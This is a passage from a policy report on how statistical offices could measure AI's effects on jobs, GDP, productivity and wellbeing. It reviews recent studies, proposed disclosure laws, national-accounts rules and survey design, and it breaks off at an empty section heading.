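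The study found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among the young comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, rather than from more of them leaving. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, similarly raise the possibility that AI is slowing hiring across the US labour market without raising unemployment.

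### ChatGPT or remote work

Goldschlag summarises three other studies that point to different causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet used job advertisements, and Frank and colleagues used online career profiles. Both studies found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Lambert and Schindler found that working from home predicted declines in early-career hiring more robustly than AI did.

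The remote-work explanation is plausible, since people can do many of the jobs exposed to AI at home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff mostly work from home might well prefer to hire people who already know the job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed occupations showed some diverging trends before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, but argue that the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below that level. They add that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it persists when they control for remote work or leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

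The economists' other main argument is that the declines appear where people use AI to replace tasks and fall mainly on the young, a pattern they say remote work would not predict. The age pattern is not convincing, because remote work should hurt the young most if it makes beginners harder to train. But remote work gives no obvious reason why jobs should disappear where AI replaces tasks and hold steady where it assists with them, which is good evidence that AI is responsible. However, the economists identify the two kinds of job from conversations with Claude, and classifiers often match such conversations to the wrong occupation.

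Education is harder to deal with. The gap shrinks when the economists compare only occupations with similar levels of education, and payroll data can't show why. Employers may have become less keen on graduates in general, for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may have reduced the demand for graduates, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists are looking for.

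The sample may also exaggerate the gap, since national surveys show a smaller one in the same direction. ADP's records lean towards larger firms and more exposed occupations. About 30 per cent lack a job title, which the economists fill in where they can from the same worker's records in other months. Because the sample follows a fixed set of firms, a job appears to be lost when a young programmer joins a start-up instead of a bank. The results hold when the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's customers may not include a typical share of new businesses.

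Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to look for an effect of AI on recent graduates' employment. They reasoned that the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. When they split occupations by AI exposure and by availability of remote work, they found some evidence linking remote work to higher unemployment in 2026.

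This weakens the case for a large effect but doesn't contradict the payroll study. The survey contains few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café as employed.

### Following graduates instead of job titles

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, designed a study that can pick up graduates who end up working outside their subject's usual occupations, such as in a café. They gave each university subject an exposure score based on the jobs that its graduates used to take. If 60 per cent of a subject's graduates went into occupations with an exposure of 0.7 and 40 per cent into occupations with an exposure of 0.2, the subject scores 0.5. Because these shares come from the years before language models spread, graduates' later choices can't affect the score. The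 economists then followed employment and earnings in Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes, a Census Bureau dataset that matches universities' graduate records with wage records.

The Bureau published *Graduating into Disruption* as a working paper in September 2026. It reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent for new graduates of the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

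The payroll study found that firms adjusted through employment and hardly at all through base pay. That finding and the result on pay can both be true because they measure different things. If a bank hires half as many analysts at the same salary, and the people it would have hired earn less elsewhere, a table of pay by occupation would not show their lower earnings. An office that wants early signs of lower pay therefore needs to track individuals' pay over time.

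The study also has broader coverage than the payroll work, which is confined to one company's customers. But it still compares exposed with unexposed groups, and remote work or a slump in technology hiring, as well as AI, may have hurt graduates of computing or business studies.

### How fast the mix of occupations changes

Large effects of AI should eventually change how many people work in each occupation. The dissimilarity index measures how much the mix has changed between two dates. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in every occupation's share of employment:

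D = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

Suppose the shares of workers in an economy's three occupations change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 45, 33 and 22 per cent. Ignoring their signs, the changes are 5, 3 and 2 points, which add up to 10. The formula halves this sum to 5 points because every share that one occupation loses is also counted as a gain in another. This means that 5 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

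The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has applied the index to the United States. Its first report, in October 2025, found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was small and had begun before AI was widespread at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. Brookings reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had also stayed steady. The latest analysis, published on 14 October 2026, found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and shifts in the mix still had not clearly followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

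The index needs no exposure scores, so errors in rating tasks don't affect it. It would register a big upheaval whatever form AI took, but it can miss smaller changes. If young workers in exposed occupations were 1 per cent of the workforce and a fifth of their jobs vanished, the index would move by only about 0.2 points. It also treats all change alike, so a hospital-building programme that drew people into nursing would raise it just as mass redundancies among typists would.

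Sampling error also pushes the index up. In most averages, random errors partly cancel out, but the index ignores the signs of changes, so errors in every occupation add to it. If an office interviewed 50,000 workers, spread evenly over 100 occupations, and another 50,000 a year later, when nothing had changed, the index would still be about 2.5 points. It would be higher with more occupations or fewer interviews. A reading therefore means little until an analyst compares it with readings from earlier decades that used the same sample size and list of occupations. Revising the list would cause a break in series.

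### Linking AI use to wage records

Exposure scores only suggest who might be using AI. By linking its business surveys to its wage records, the Census Bureau could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, and Goldschlag recommends linking them regularly.

Suppose firms that later adopted AI used to hire 10 junior staff a year for every 100 employees and now hire 7, while similar firms that never adopted it went from 8 to 7. The adopters' hiring fell by 3 and the others' by 1, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 2. Subtracting the non-adopters' change removes the effect of anything that hit both groups, such as a recession. Hosseini and Lichtinger made a similar comparison with private data. They used job advertisements to find firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI, and found that these firms had reduced junior hiring.

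The Bureau could work on a much larger scale. The full sample of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey has about 1.2 million firms. If a tenth of them reply and 18 per cent of those use AI, the link would cover about 22,000 AI-using firms and the records of all their employees. Goldschlag also wants AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year, which would add firms and detail.

Even so, adopters are not a random selection of firms. A fast-growing company may buy AI and hire more people, and the hiring would look like an effect of AI. Comparing trends from before adoption helps, but only if the survey recorded roughly when each firm started using AI. A second problem would remain even with perfect data. Suppose a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, and grows from 100 staff to 105 while the rival shrinks from 100 to 90. Comparing the two firms suggests that AI added 15 jobs,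 when their total employment fell by 5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention such effects as a reason why studies of adopting firms are not yet conclusive. An office could reduce the problem by comparing whole industries or local labour markets as well as firms.

Wage records would be much more informative if they included occupations. The Bureau already publishes figures on hires, separations and earnings by industry, place, age and sex. If it could add occupation, it could show directly whether law firms were hiring fewer paralegals in their twenties. Goldschlag proposes getting occupations from tax returns or from employers' quarterly filings, but both have drawbacks. By 2024, Bryant and colleagues had made good progress in converting the occupations on tax returns into standard codes, but people write them in their own words, once a year, and many returns come in long after the job began.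 Employers' quarterly filings would be more accurate and timely, but every state would have to ask for the same codes in the same way.

The linked records would still arrive too late to give early warning. Estimates of the delay in the Bureau's published figures range from four to nine months. For faster evidence, Goldschlag suggests adding a question on AI use to the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. The survey is too small to track occupations, but it could show within weeks whether openings were falling faster at workplaces that use AI than at others.

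### Making employers report AI layoffs

Some legislators would rather require employers to report when AI leads to job losses. US law already obliges large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would make them state in the notice whether AI was a factor. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a broader bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large employers and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people, because of AI, they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left unfilled for the same reason. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

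Since March 2025, New York has asked employers, on its form for announcing mass layoffs, whether automation or new technology was among the reasons. Employers who answer yes must name the technology. No employer answered yes in the first few months. It is unclear from the form whether AI played no part in these layoffs or employers preferred not to disclose it.

Employers have reasons both to understate and to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Blaming AI risks bad publicity and perhaps a politician's attention, but a chief executive who overhired may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. "Because of AI" is also vague. A company could give that answer on a form whether it dismissed 500 people because AI could do their work or to pay for data centres.

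Notices of mass layoffs would also miss most of what the payroll and graduate studies found. Firms don't file a notice when they hire fewer beginners, which may be the main way they are cutting back. The notices also leave out layoffs below the legal threshold, staff who retire and aren't replaced, and freelancers who lose work to AI. The Hawley-Warner bill does cover unfilled posts, but it relies on managers to count them and give the reason.

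A reporting duty would be more useful if it covered only facts that employers know. Employers could report the occupation and age of everyone they lay off, and the Department of Labor could pass the notices to the Census Bureau to match with its data on which firms use AI. Statisticians could then look for AI's part in the layoffs without relying on employers to say what caused them.

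## Counting AI in GDP and productivity

If AI takes over work that firms used to hire people for, output per hour worked should rise, so GDP and productivity figures are the obvious place to look for AI's effect on the whole economy. These figures depend a good deal on whether national accountants, the statisticians who compile GDP, record spending on AI as a running cost or as investment.

### Running costs and investment

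GDP is the sum of every producer's value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other producers and uses up. Suppose a law firm sells advice for 100 and pays a software company 10 for a program that drafts contracts. If accountants record the 10 as a running cost, the law firm's value added is 90 and the software company's is 10. The total is 100, the same as if the firm had drafted the contracts without the program, so the program can raise GDP only by helping the firm sell more. If accountants record the 10 as investment, because the program will last for years, they don't subtract it, so the firm's value added is 100 and the total is 110.

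The same applies to a program that the firm's own staff write. Accountants add its value to the firm's output if they treat it as investment, but not if they treat it as a running cost. The effect is smaller for government, because accountants already value most government output by what it costs, including wages. Recording a department's database as an asset adds only its yearly depreciation to output.

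National accountants have already moved two large items, software and research and development (R&D), from running costs to investment. Software became an asset in the 1993 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for GDP, according to van de Ven (2022). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) made the change six years later, in 1999. The BEA published a trial account for R&D in 1994, and the 2008 edition of the SNA listed R&D as an asset. US GDP has included it as investment since 2013, nineteen years after the trial account.

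The economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel estimated that in 2003 US businesses spent about $800 billion, or about 7 per cent of GDP, on intangibles that accountants did not record as investment. This left more than $3 trillion of intangible capital out of the official figures. Makridis and Brynjolfsson repeat both numbers in Brookings' *Counting AI*. The spending included R&D, which accountants now record as investment, and brands, staff training and reorganisation, which they mostly still do not. Those costs matter for AI because a firm may spend far more on the months its staff take to learn the software and rearrange their work than on the software itself.

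### From yearly investment to a stock of capital

Investment made this year helps production in later years, so accountants also estimate how much capital has built up. They use the formula

K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + I(t)

where K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, I(t) is that year's investment, and d is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that wears out or goes out of date each year. Suppose a firm starts with nothing and invests 10 a year in AI software, and d is 0.33. After one year its stock is 10. In the second year it loses a third of that and adds another 10, which makes 16.7, and in the third year the stock reaches 21.2. The stock stops growing at about 30, when each year's loss equals the 10 invested.

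The answer is sensitive to the depreciation rate:

| Depreciation rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 | 18.5 | 25.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 30.3 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 |

The depreciation rate for private firms' assets does not affect GDP, but it does affect how much output growth economists attribute to capital and how much to better ways of working. Nobody knows the right rate for AI. An AI system that learns from use might last longer than ordinary software, but companies that sell language models often replace them within a year.

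The BEA has tried out the formula on data. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, Santiago Calderón (2026) estimated how much American organisations invest in data for their own use. He used the same depreciation rate as for software, one third, which assumes an average life of five years. Such data have no market price, so he valued them at cost. For each occupation, he multiplied the number of workers by their average pay and by the share of their time spent producing data. He estimated this share largely from the skills listed in job advertisements, putting it at 90 per cent for data entry clerks, 60 per cent for database administrators and 30 per cent for accountants. He then scaled up the total to cover computers, energy and other costs.

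Investment in data came to $875 billion in 2024, about 3 per cent of GDP, but counting it raises average GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points a year. A new item changes the growth rate only if it grows at a different rate from the rest of GDP. Real investment in data grew by about 4.5 per cent a year and GDP by 2.1 per cent, and multiplying the difference by data's 3 per cent share of GDP gives 0.07 points. AI know-how might have a much larger effect because it may be growing much faster. If it were 1 per cent of GDP and growing by 50 per cent a year, leaving it out would lower measured growth by about half a percentage point a year.

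Valuing a product by its cost works badly when AI does the work. If one clerk with an AI model can build a database in the time it used to take five, its cost falls by almost four-fifths, and so does recorded investment, although the firm has the same database. Market prices are often no easier to use. Coyle and Poquiz point out that a price needs a unit, and that it is unclear what the unit of an AI-generated song would be.

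A price index can correct for the fall in cost. Accountants divide spending by the index to get real investment, so if both fall by four-fifths, real investment stays the same. The BEA's trial index would fall much too slowly. It starts from changes in the cost of labour and other inputs, then subtracts the average productivity growth of the data processing and programming industries over the past five years. A sudden jump in productivity therefore enters the index at a fifth of its size in the first year. The factor that scales up labour costs is a ten-year average and would adjust even more slowly. If firms replaced half their data clerks with AI agents in one year, the method would probably show a steep fall in real investment in data, even if they produced as much data as before. Analysts who used this series in an early warning system could mistake rapid automation for a slump.

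### Price indices for AI

AI products that companies sell do have prices, but their quality changes too fast to compare those prices directly from year to year. Suppose firms spend $100 on AI models in each of two years, and the later models do twice as much per dollar. Real spending rises to $200 if the price index halves to reflect this, but only to about $105 if accountants use a general software index that falls by 5 per cent.

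Technical measures of progress can't show which price index is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. Treating this as a price cut would triple real spending in a year, but few customers would agree that they were getting three times as much. Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest adjusting software price indices with benchmark scores or users' ratings. Users' ratings seem the better choice, since a model can improve greatly on a mathematics benchmark without getting better at sorting invoices.

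The choice of price index for an AI product affects real GDP only when households or foreign customers buy the product, or when a firm buys it as an asset. When an insurer buys an AI service to process claims, a lower price index raises the AI company's real output and the insurer's real inputs by the same amount. Real GDP does not change, but some of the productivity growth moves from the insurer to the AI company.

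The economist Chad Syverson argued in 2017 that unmeasured quality improvements would have to be implausibly large to explain the slowdown in US productivity growth. Makridis and Brynjolfsson reply that his calculation covered only three computer-related industries, and that AI is changing many others. Their objection is a good reason to repeat the calculation, but it is not yet evidence that price indices are missing large gains from AI.

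### The productivity J-curve

Accountants still treat most of the cost of adopting AI as a running cost, which makes productivity growth look too low during adoption and too high afterwards. Suppose a firm's staff can make goods worth 105 a year. One year they spend part of their time trying out AI tools, cleaning up data and redesigning their work, so they produce goods worth 100 and AI know-how worth 5, but accountants record only the 100. The next year they return to production, working the same hours, and the know-how helps them make an extra 2. Recorded output per hour rises 7%, from 100 to 107, while actual output per hour, including the know-how, rises about 2%, from 105 to 107.

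| Year | Sales | Unrecorded know-how | Recorded change in output per hour | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 105 | 0 | – | – |
| Adopting AI | 100 | 5 | −4.8% | 0% |
| Using AI | 107 | 0 | +7.0% | +1.9% |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve and use it to explain Solow's paradox. The dip appears only while firms are increasing their investment in know-how. If a firm put 5 into know-how every year, its recorded level of productivity would be too low, but its recorded growth rate would be about right.

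Total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, is distorted in a second way. The extra 2 comes from know-how that the firm paid for a year earlier. Because the recorded capital stock omits that know-how, economists would credit the 2 to general progress.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity was about 16 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after allowing for unrecorded know-how related to computers and software. They inferred the amount of this know-how from companies' stock market values, which are often higher than the value of their recorded assets. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' hopes, so using the method during the current AI boom could greatly overstate know-how.

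*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, 2025) provides more direct evidence from US factories, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Factories that began using AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, with the losses concentrated among older ones. Among factories that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew more strongly over time. Looking only at survivors weakens this result, because the factories AI harmed most may have closed. The findings may also not apply to generative AI, which the study mostly predates, because adopting a chatbot requires less rebuilding than adding AI to a production line.

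The factory study also casts doubt on how much of the dip is hidden investment. About a third of the losses at older factories came from abandoning structured production management, which looks more like damage than building an asset. Productivity figures alone can't distinguish the two. A statistical office could ask firms how many hours staff spend setting up AI and learning to use it. If those hours fell and productivity did not recover within a few years, the J-curve would be a poor explanation of the dip.

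### What the 2025 standard changes

The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA) in March 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *2025 SNA Implementation*. AI had no explicit place in the previous edition. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance note behind the change, defines AI as a computer program that emulates human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. It makes AI an "of which" item within software, so a country would publish its total investment in software and, if possible, how much of it was AI. National accountants already counted AI programs as software, so showing them separately doesn't change GDP.

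The new treatment of data changes GDP. Under the old rules, a database that a company built to sell was an asset, but the data it gathered for its own use were not. Under the new rules, those data are also an asset if the company uses them for more than a year.

| What a firm pays for | How accountants record it |
|---|---|
| An AI model it builds for its own use | Investment in software, usually at cost |
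| Data it produces to train that model | Investment in data |
| A model it buys, or licenses for years with the risks of ownership | Investment in software, at market price |
| A subscription without a long-term contract | Running cost |
| A self-driving tractor | Investment in machinery, with the AI as part of the tractor |
| Training staff and reorganising work | Running cost |

The working group put training data in a separate category so that accountants would not count the data twice. It concedes that this gives similar models different recorded values, because the price of a model that a company sells covers the cost of the data, while the recorded value of a model for the company's own use leaves it out.

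The rule on subscriptions matters more, because under it much of the spending on AI will still count as a running cost. If two firms use the same model equally, but one pays 36 in advance for a three-year licence and the other pays 1 a month, the first adds 36 to this year's investment and the second adds nothing. If suppliers moved their customers from licences to subscriptions, recorded investment in AI would fall even if nobody used it less.

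The new rules also leave open how to identify the AI within software. *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, an International Monetary Fund presentation by Strassner, lists experimental estimates of AI software as a high-priority next step. The OECD working paper *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works around the problem by multiplying existing totals for EU countries, such as R&D spending, by an estimate of the share that concerns AI. The estimate is based on patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. This method gives a rough level of AI investment, but patents and degree courses change too slowly to show a sudden rise.

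Asking firms would be better, but in 2025 the Census Bureau planned to drop software spending from its main yearly survey of businesses. The Foundation for American Innovation, in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), asked the bureau to keep that item and add one on AI that covered purchases, subscriptions and models built in-house. A combined figure would avoid the need to distinguish licences from subscriptions, although firms would find it hard to separate out AI features that come with ordinary software.

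The United Nations wants all countries to apply the new standard in 2029 or 2030, but these dates are only guidelines. In the European Union, the accounts also help determine what each member pays into the common budget, as EU Reporter explains, so the change also affects public money. Statistics Canada has been estimating the value of data since 2019, so even a pioneer may need ten years to get from first estimates to including data in official GDP.

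### Satellite accounts for AI

A satellite account is linked to GDP but can show one activity in more detail, or under different definitions, without changing GDP. This lets a statistical office publish an estimate years before the international rules change, as the BEA did with R&D in 1994 and later with the digital economy. An AI account would have to draw much of its content from entries scattered across the national accounts. According to New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026), which summarises three BEA working papers, the US accounts have no separate line for AI, and AI enters GDP through software, R&D, chips and services.

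Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose an AI account as the slower part of a two-part plan. Accountants would separate spending on AI chips, data centres and AI research from the broad categories that now include it, and trace this investment across borders. They would record AI services as an input that each industry buys, as they already do for legal services. Labour statisticians would collect data on tasks and link them to productivity, and a further account would cover what AI does in the home.

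The two economists also want the account to subtract hidden costs, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks and the losses to writers and artists when AI companies train models on their work. Subtracting the cost of cyberattacks makes sense because they destroy value. But when a publisher loses readers to a chatbot, the AI company gains much of what the publisher loses, so subtracting that loss from a national total would count a transfer between two firms as a loss for the country.

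The faster part of the plan is a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI companies already count the tokens, or fragments of text, that their models process. The companies would convert these counts, along with images and other output, into a common unit and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would set the technical standards, and surveys of workers would supplement this data.

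An index based on token use would be quick to produce and would spare firms another questionnaire, but a token is not a fixed amount of work. A new model may use ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer, and a more efficient one may use fewer. The index would also assign some use to the wrong industry. When a hospital uses AI inside its records software, the index would count that use under the software supplier's industry, because the supplier is the AI company's customer.

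Makridis and Brynjolfsson's advice on interpreting the index is also too favourable to AI. If productivity and AI use rise together in an industry, they would probably attribute the gain to technology. If use is high and productivity stays low, they suggest that GDP may not be capturing the benefits. Either result would be treated as evidence that AI is beneficial. A government should decide in advance what combination of figures would show that AI was not raising productivity.

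A smaller satellite account would be more practical. It could report each industry's total spending on AI, including subscriptions, and investment in data centres, with the imported part shown separately. An experimental table could add the cost of staff time spent adopting AI, which would give a first estimate of the know-how behind the J-curve. The account would probably appear once a year, too late for early warning, but it would let statisticians check faster indicators such as token counts against actual spending.

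### AI in GDP and productivity so far

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from building data centres. Carollo and colleagues, whose paper the Federal Reserve published on 12 November 2026, found that investment in data centres and their equipment had climbed sharply. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. The report also gives the paper's middle scenario, in which spending passes $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, more than 2 per cent of GDP.

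About half of this money goes on imports, mainly high-tech equipment. Accountants subtract imports because GDP covers only what a country produces itself, so $880 billion of spending would represent roughly $440 billion of American production. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to the change in GDP as imports of computers and chips subtracted from it. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, so it understates what the boom adds to GDP.

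Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the data centre building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. These effects come from higher demand, and in the model they would reverse if the boom ended. Running the new data centres may matter more in future. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that the services the centres produce could soon add an amount to GDP comparable to the investment.

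Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues found that prices for a group of consumer goods including video, audio and computing equipment rose by almost 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 per cent in each of the previous three years. Demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips and storage. If price indices for data centre equipment lag behind such increases, the accounts will overstate how much real capital companies are installing.

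The evidence on productivity is weaker. Output per worker in the US information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy (FRED Blog, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, 2026). But the sector's productivity had already grown by an average of 7.7 per cent a year since 2010. Data centres also employ few people, so installing more machines in them raises output per worker even if AI makes nobody better at their job. In a survey described in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), American executives said that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived.

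Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting gains are likely. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when just over a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

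## Measuring effects on people's lives

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. A subscription to one adds the same amount to GDP whether the chatbot comforts a widower or keeps him from seeing his friends. Statistical offices have to ask people about their lives to find out which happens more often, and most have done so routinely only since the 2010s.

### How wellbeing entered official statistics

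In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring social progress. Its 2009 report recommended that statistical offices collect data on subjective wellbeing, meaning how people experience and judge their own lives. According to the OECD (2025), few rich countries collected such data even in 2013, and their questions often differed.

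Britain started early. The prime minister, David Cameron, launched a programme to measure national wellbeing in November 2010, and from April 2011 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put four questions in a large household survey. It asks people, "overall":

- how satisfied they are with their life nowadays
- to what extent they feel that the things they do in their life are worthwhile
- how happy they felt yesterday
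- how anxious they felt yesterday.

People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The questions cover three things that the OECD treats as separate: how people judge their lives, how they feel at a particular time, and how meaningful they find what they do.

The OECD (2013) then issued guidelines with five core questions, and told offices to give priority to life satisfaction and ask about it first. By 2023 close to 90 per cent of its members collected life satisfaction in national household surveys, most of them every year, but they still measured emotions and meaning in different ways. The 2025 revision therefore cut the core to three questions, on life satisfaction, whether life feels worthwhile, and pain, which is new. It moved questions about yesterday's emotions to optional modules. The shorter core may persuade more offices to adopt it. But an office that wants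 early warning should keep the anxiety question, since worry about AI could rise long before people judge their whole lives to be worse.

### What made the figures usable

ONS interviewers read out a fixed introduction, which reminds respondents that there are no right or wrong answers, and the wording is now a harmonised standard for other government surveys. The ONS tested the questions extensively before settling on them (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, 2020). It surveyed about 165,000 adults in the first year, so it could publish results for local areas as well as the whole country.

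The series can move quickly when something large happens. In late March 2020, as Britain went into lockdown, about half of adults reported high anxiety, compared with about a fifth at the end of 2019. The two figures came from different surveys, which may explain some of the jump, but hardly all of it.

The effect on policy has been more modest. More than half of OECD members use these measures in national wellbeing programmes, and some use them when drawing up budgets. Guidance from the UK Treasury in 2021 let officials value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year at about £13,000 when comparing projects. But strategies that cite wellbeing figures are easier to find than decisions that those figures reversed. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing closed in 2024 after ten years.

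The OECD also recommends wellbeing data as an early warning sign, because people with low wellbeing tend to have worse health and do worse at work later. This evidence is mostly about individuals, so it does not show that a fall in a national average would give a government useful warning of later problems.

### Faults in the answers, and what offices do about them

People rate their lives differently depending on what they have just been thinking about. The economist Angus Deaton found that in Gallup's daily poll of Americans, asking about politics first lowered these ratings by more than the worst of the 2008 financial crisis had. The usual remedy is to ask about life satisfaction before anything else, as the OECD recommends and the Census Bureau does in its household survey. A questionnaire on AI should do the same, because questions about losing a job to software would probably lower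 the ratings that follow.

The interview method also affects people's answers. Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos found that people in the British survey reported higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face. An office can keep the mix of methods constant and record which one was used for each person. If it has to move a survey online, it can run the old and new methods side by side for a time, as it would with a change of wording.

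Adaptation is a harder problem. People get used to new circumstances, so an office worker who now spends her day correcting AI drafts might report lower satisfaction for a year and then return to her old score, although the job is no better. Sen warned that poor people may report contentment because they have learned to expect little. But adaptation is often incomplete. Andrew Clark and colleagues used twenty years of German data and found that people adapted to marriage, divorce and widowhood, but that men hardly adapted to unemployment. The worker's recovery may also be real, in which case the survey should record it. Neither point fully answers Sen's concern, so statistical offices should publish facts such as working hours and time spent alone next to the scores.

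Averages can hide the people who are worst off. Suppose 100 people all rate their lives at 7. A year later, 90 of them say 7.5 and 10 say 3. The average has risen to 7.05, although a tenth of the group are much worse off. The ONS therefore also publishes the share of people who score 4 or below. This share is especially important for AI companions, because *Lonely by design*, a think-tank review from ISIS Malaysia, concludes that the harms fall mainly on heavy users and people with little social support.

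Critics add that two people who feel the same may give different scores, such as 6 and 8. The OECD replies that researchers can allow for differences in how people use the scale without discarding the data. These differences matter more when comparing countries than when following one country over time, unless the mix of people answering changes.

### Which effects of AI to follow

National averages would be a poor way to detect harm from AI. If 5 per cent of adults used an AI companion heavily and each lost half a point of life satisfaction, the average would fall by 0.025 points, too little to notice. A statistical office needs to know who uses AI and for what, and to ask the same people about specific parts of their lives.

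| Effect | What to ask | Existing survey that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and companionship | How often people feel lonely, and how often they talk to AI for company | US Census Bureau household survey |
| Learning | How students use AI, with tests they take without it | PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds |
| Trust in information | Whether people check what AI tells them | Pew Research Center's panel of US adults |
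| Privacy | Whether people have withheld data or given up a service | Eurostat's yearly survey of internet use |
| Control over work | Whether workers can choose the order, method and speed of their tasks | European Working Conditions Survey |

Most of these questions are about what people do, because opinions about AI are hard to interpret. Self-reports are not enough to measure effects on learning, because pupils can't easily tell whether AI is helping them learn. In a survey of nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, the Digital Wellness Lab (2026), a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, found that AI could both support learning and interfere with it. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in a Turkish secondary school, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems, but then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it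 than pupils who had practised without one.

Surveys should also ask what people use AI for and for how many hours. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that among 15-year-olds, using the internet for communication, news or learning was associated with higher life satisfaction, while using it for social media or gaming was associated with lower satisfaction. Very heavy use of any kind was also associated with lower satisfaction. A single question on whether someone uses AI would not distinguish between purposes or between light and heavy use.

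### Time-use diaries

A time-use survey records what people did over a whole day. The BLS has run the American Time Use Survey since 2003. An interviewer phones one person in each sampled household and asks about the previous day, noting each activity, how long it took, and who else was there. In some years the interviewer has also picked three activities and asked how happy, tired or stressed the person felt during them. The OECD considers such surveys well suited to measuring emotions, because people report feelings most accurately within about a day.

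The main advantage of time-use diaries for studying AI is that they show what an activity replaces, because a day has a fixed length. An hour with an AI companion is probably harmless if it replaces television, but may not be if it replaces dinner with a friend. A survey that measures only hours with AI cannot distinguish the two cases.

Under its current categories, the American Time Use Survey would probably record a conversation with a chatbot as leisure on a computer, and it would show the user as alone because the chatbot isn't a person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could add a code for conversation with AI at little cost. But the survey interviews only about 8,000 people a year, so if 3 per cent of adults talked to an AI companion on a given day, only about 240 of its diaries would include such a conversation. That is enough for a rough national estimate each year, but not for separate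 estimates for teenagers or people over 70.

### What official surveys have found

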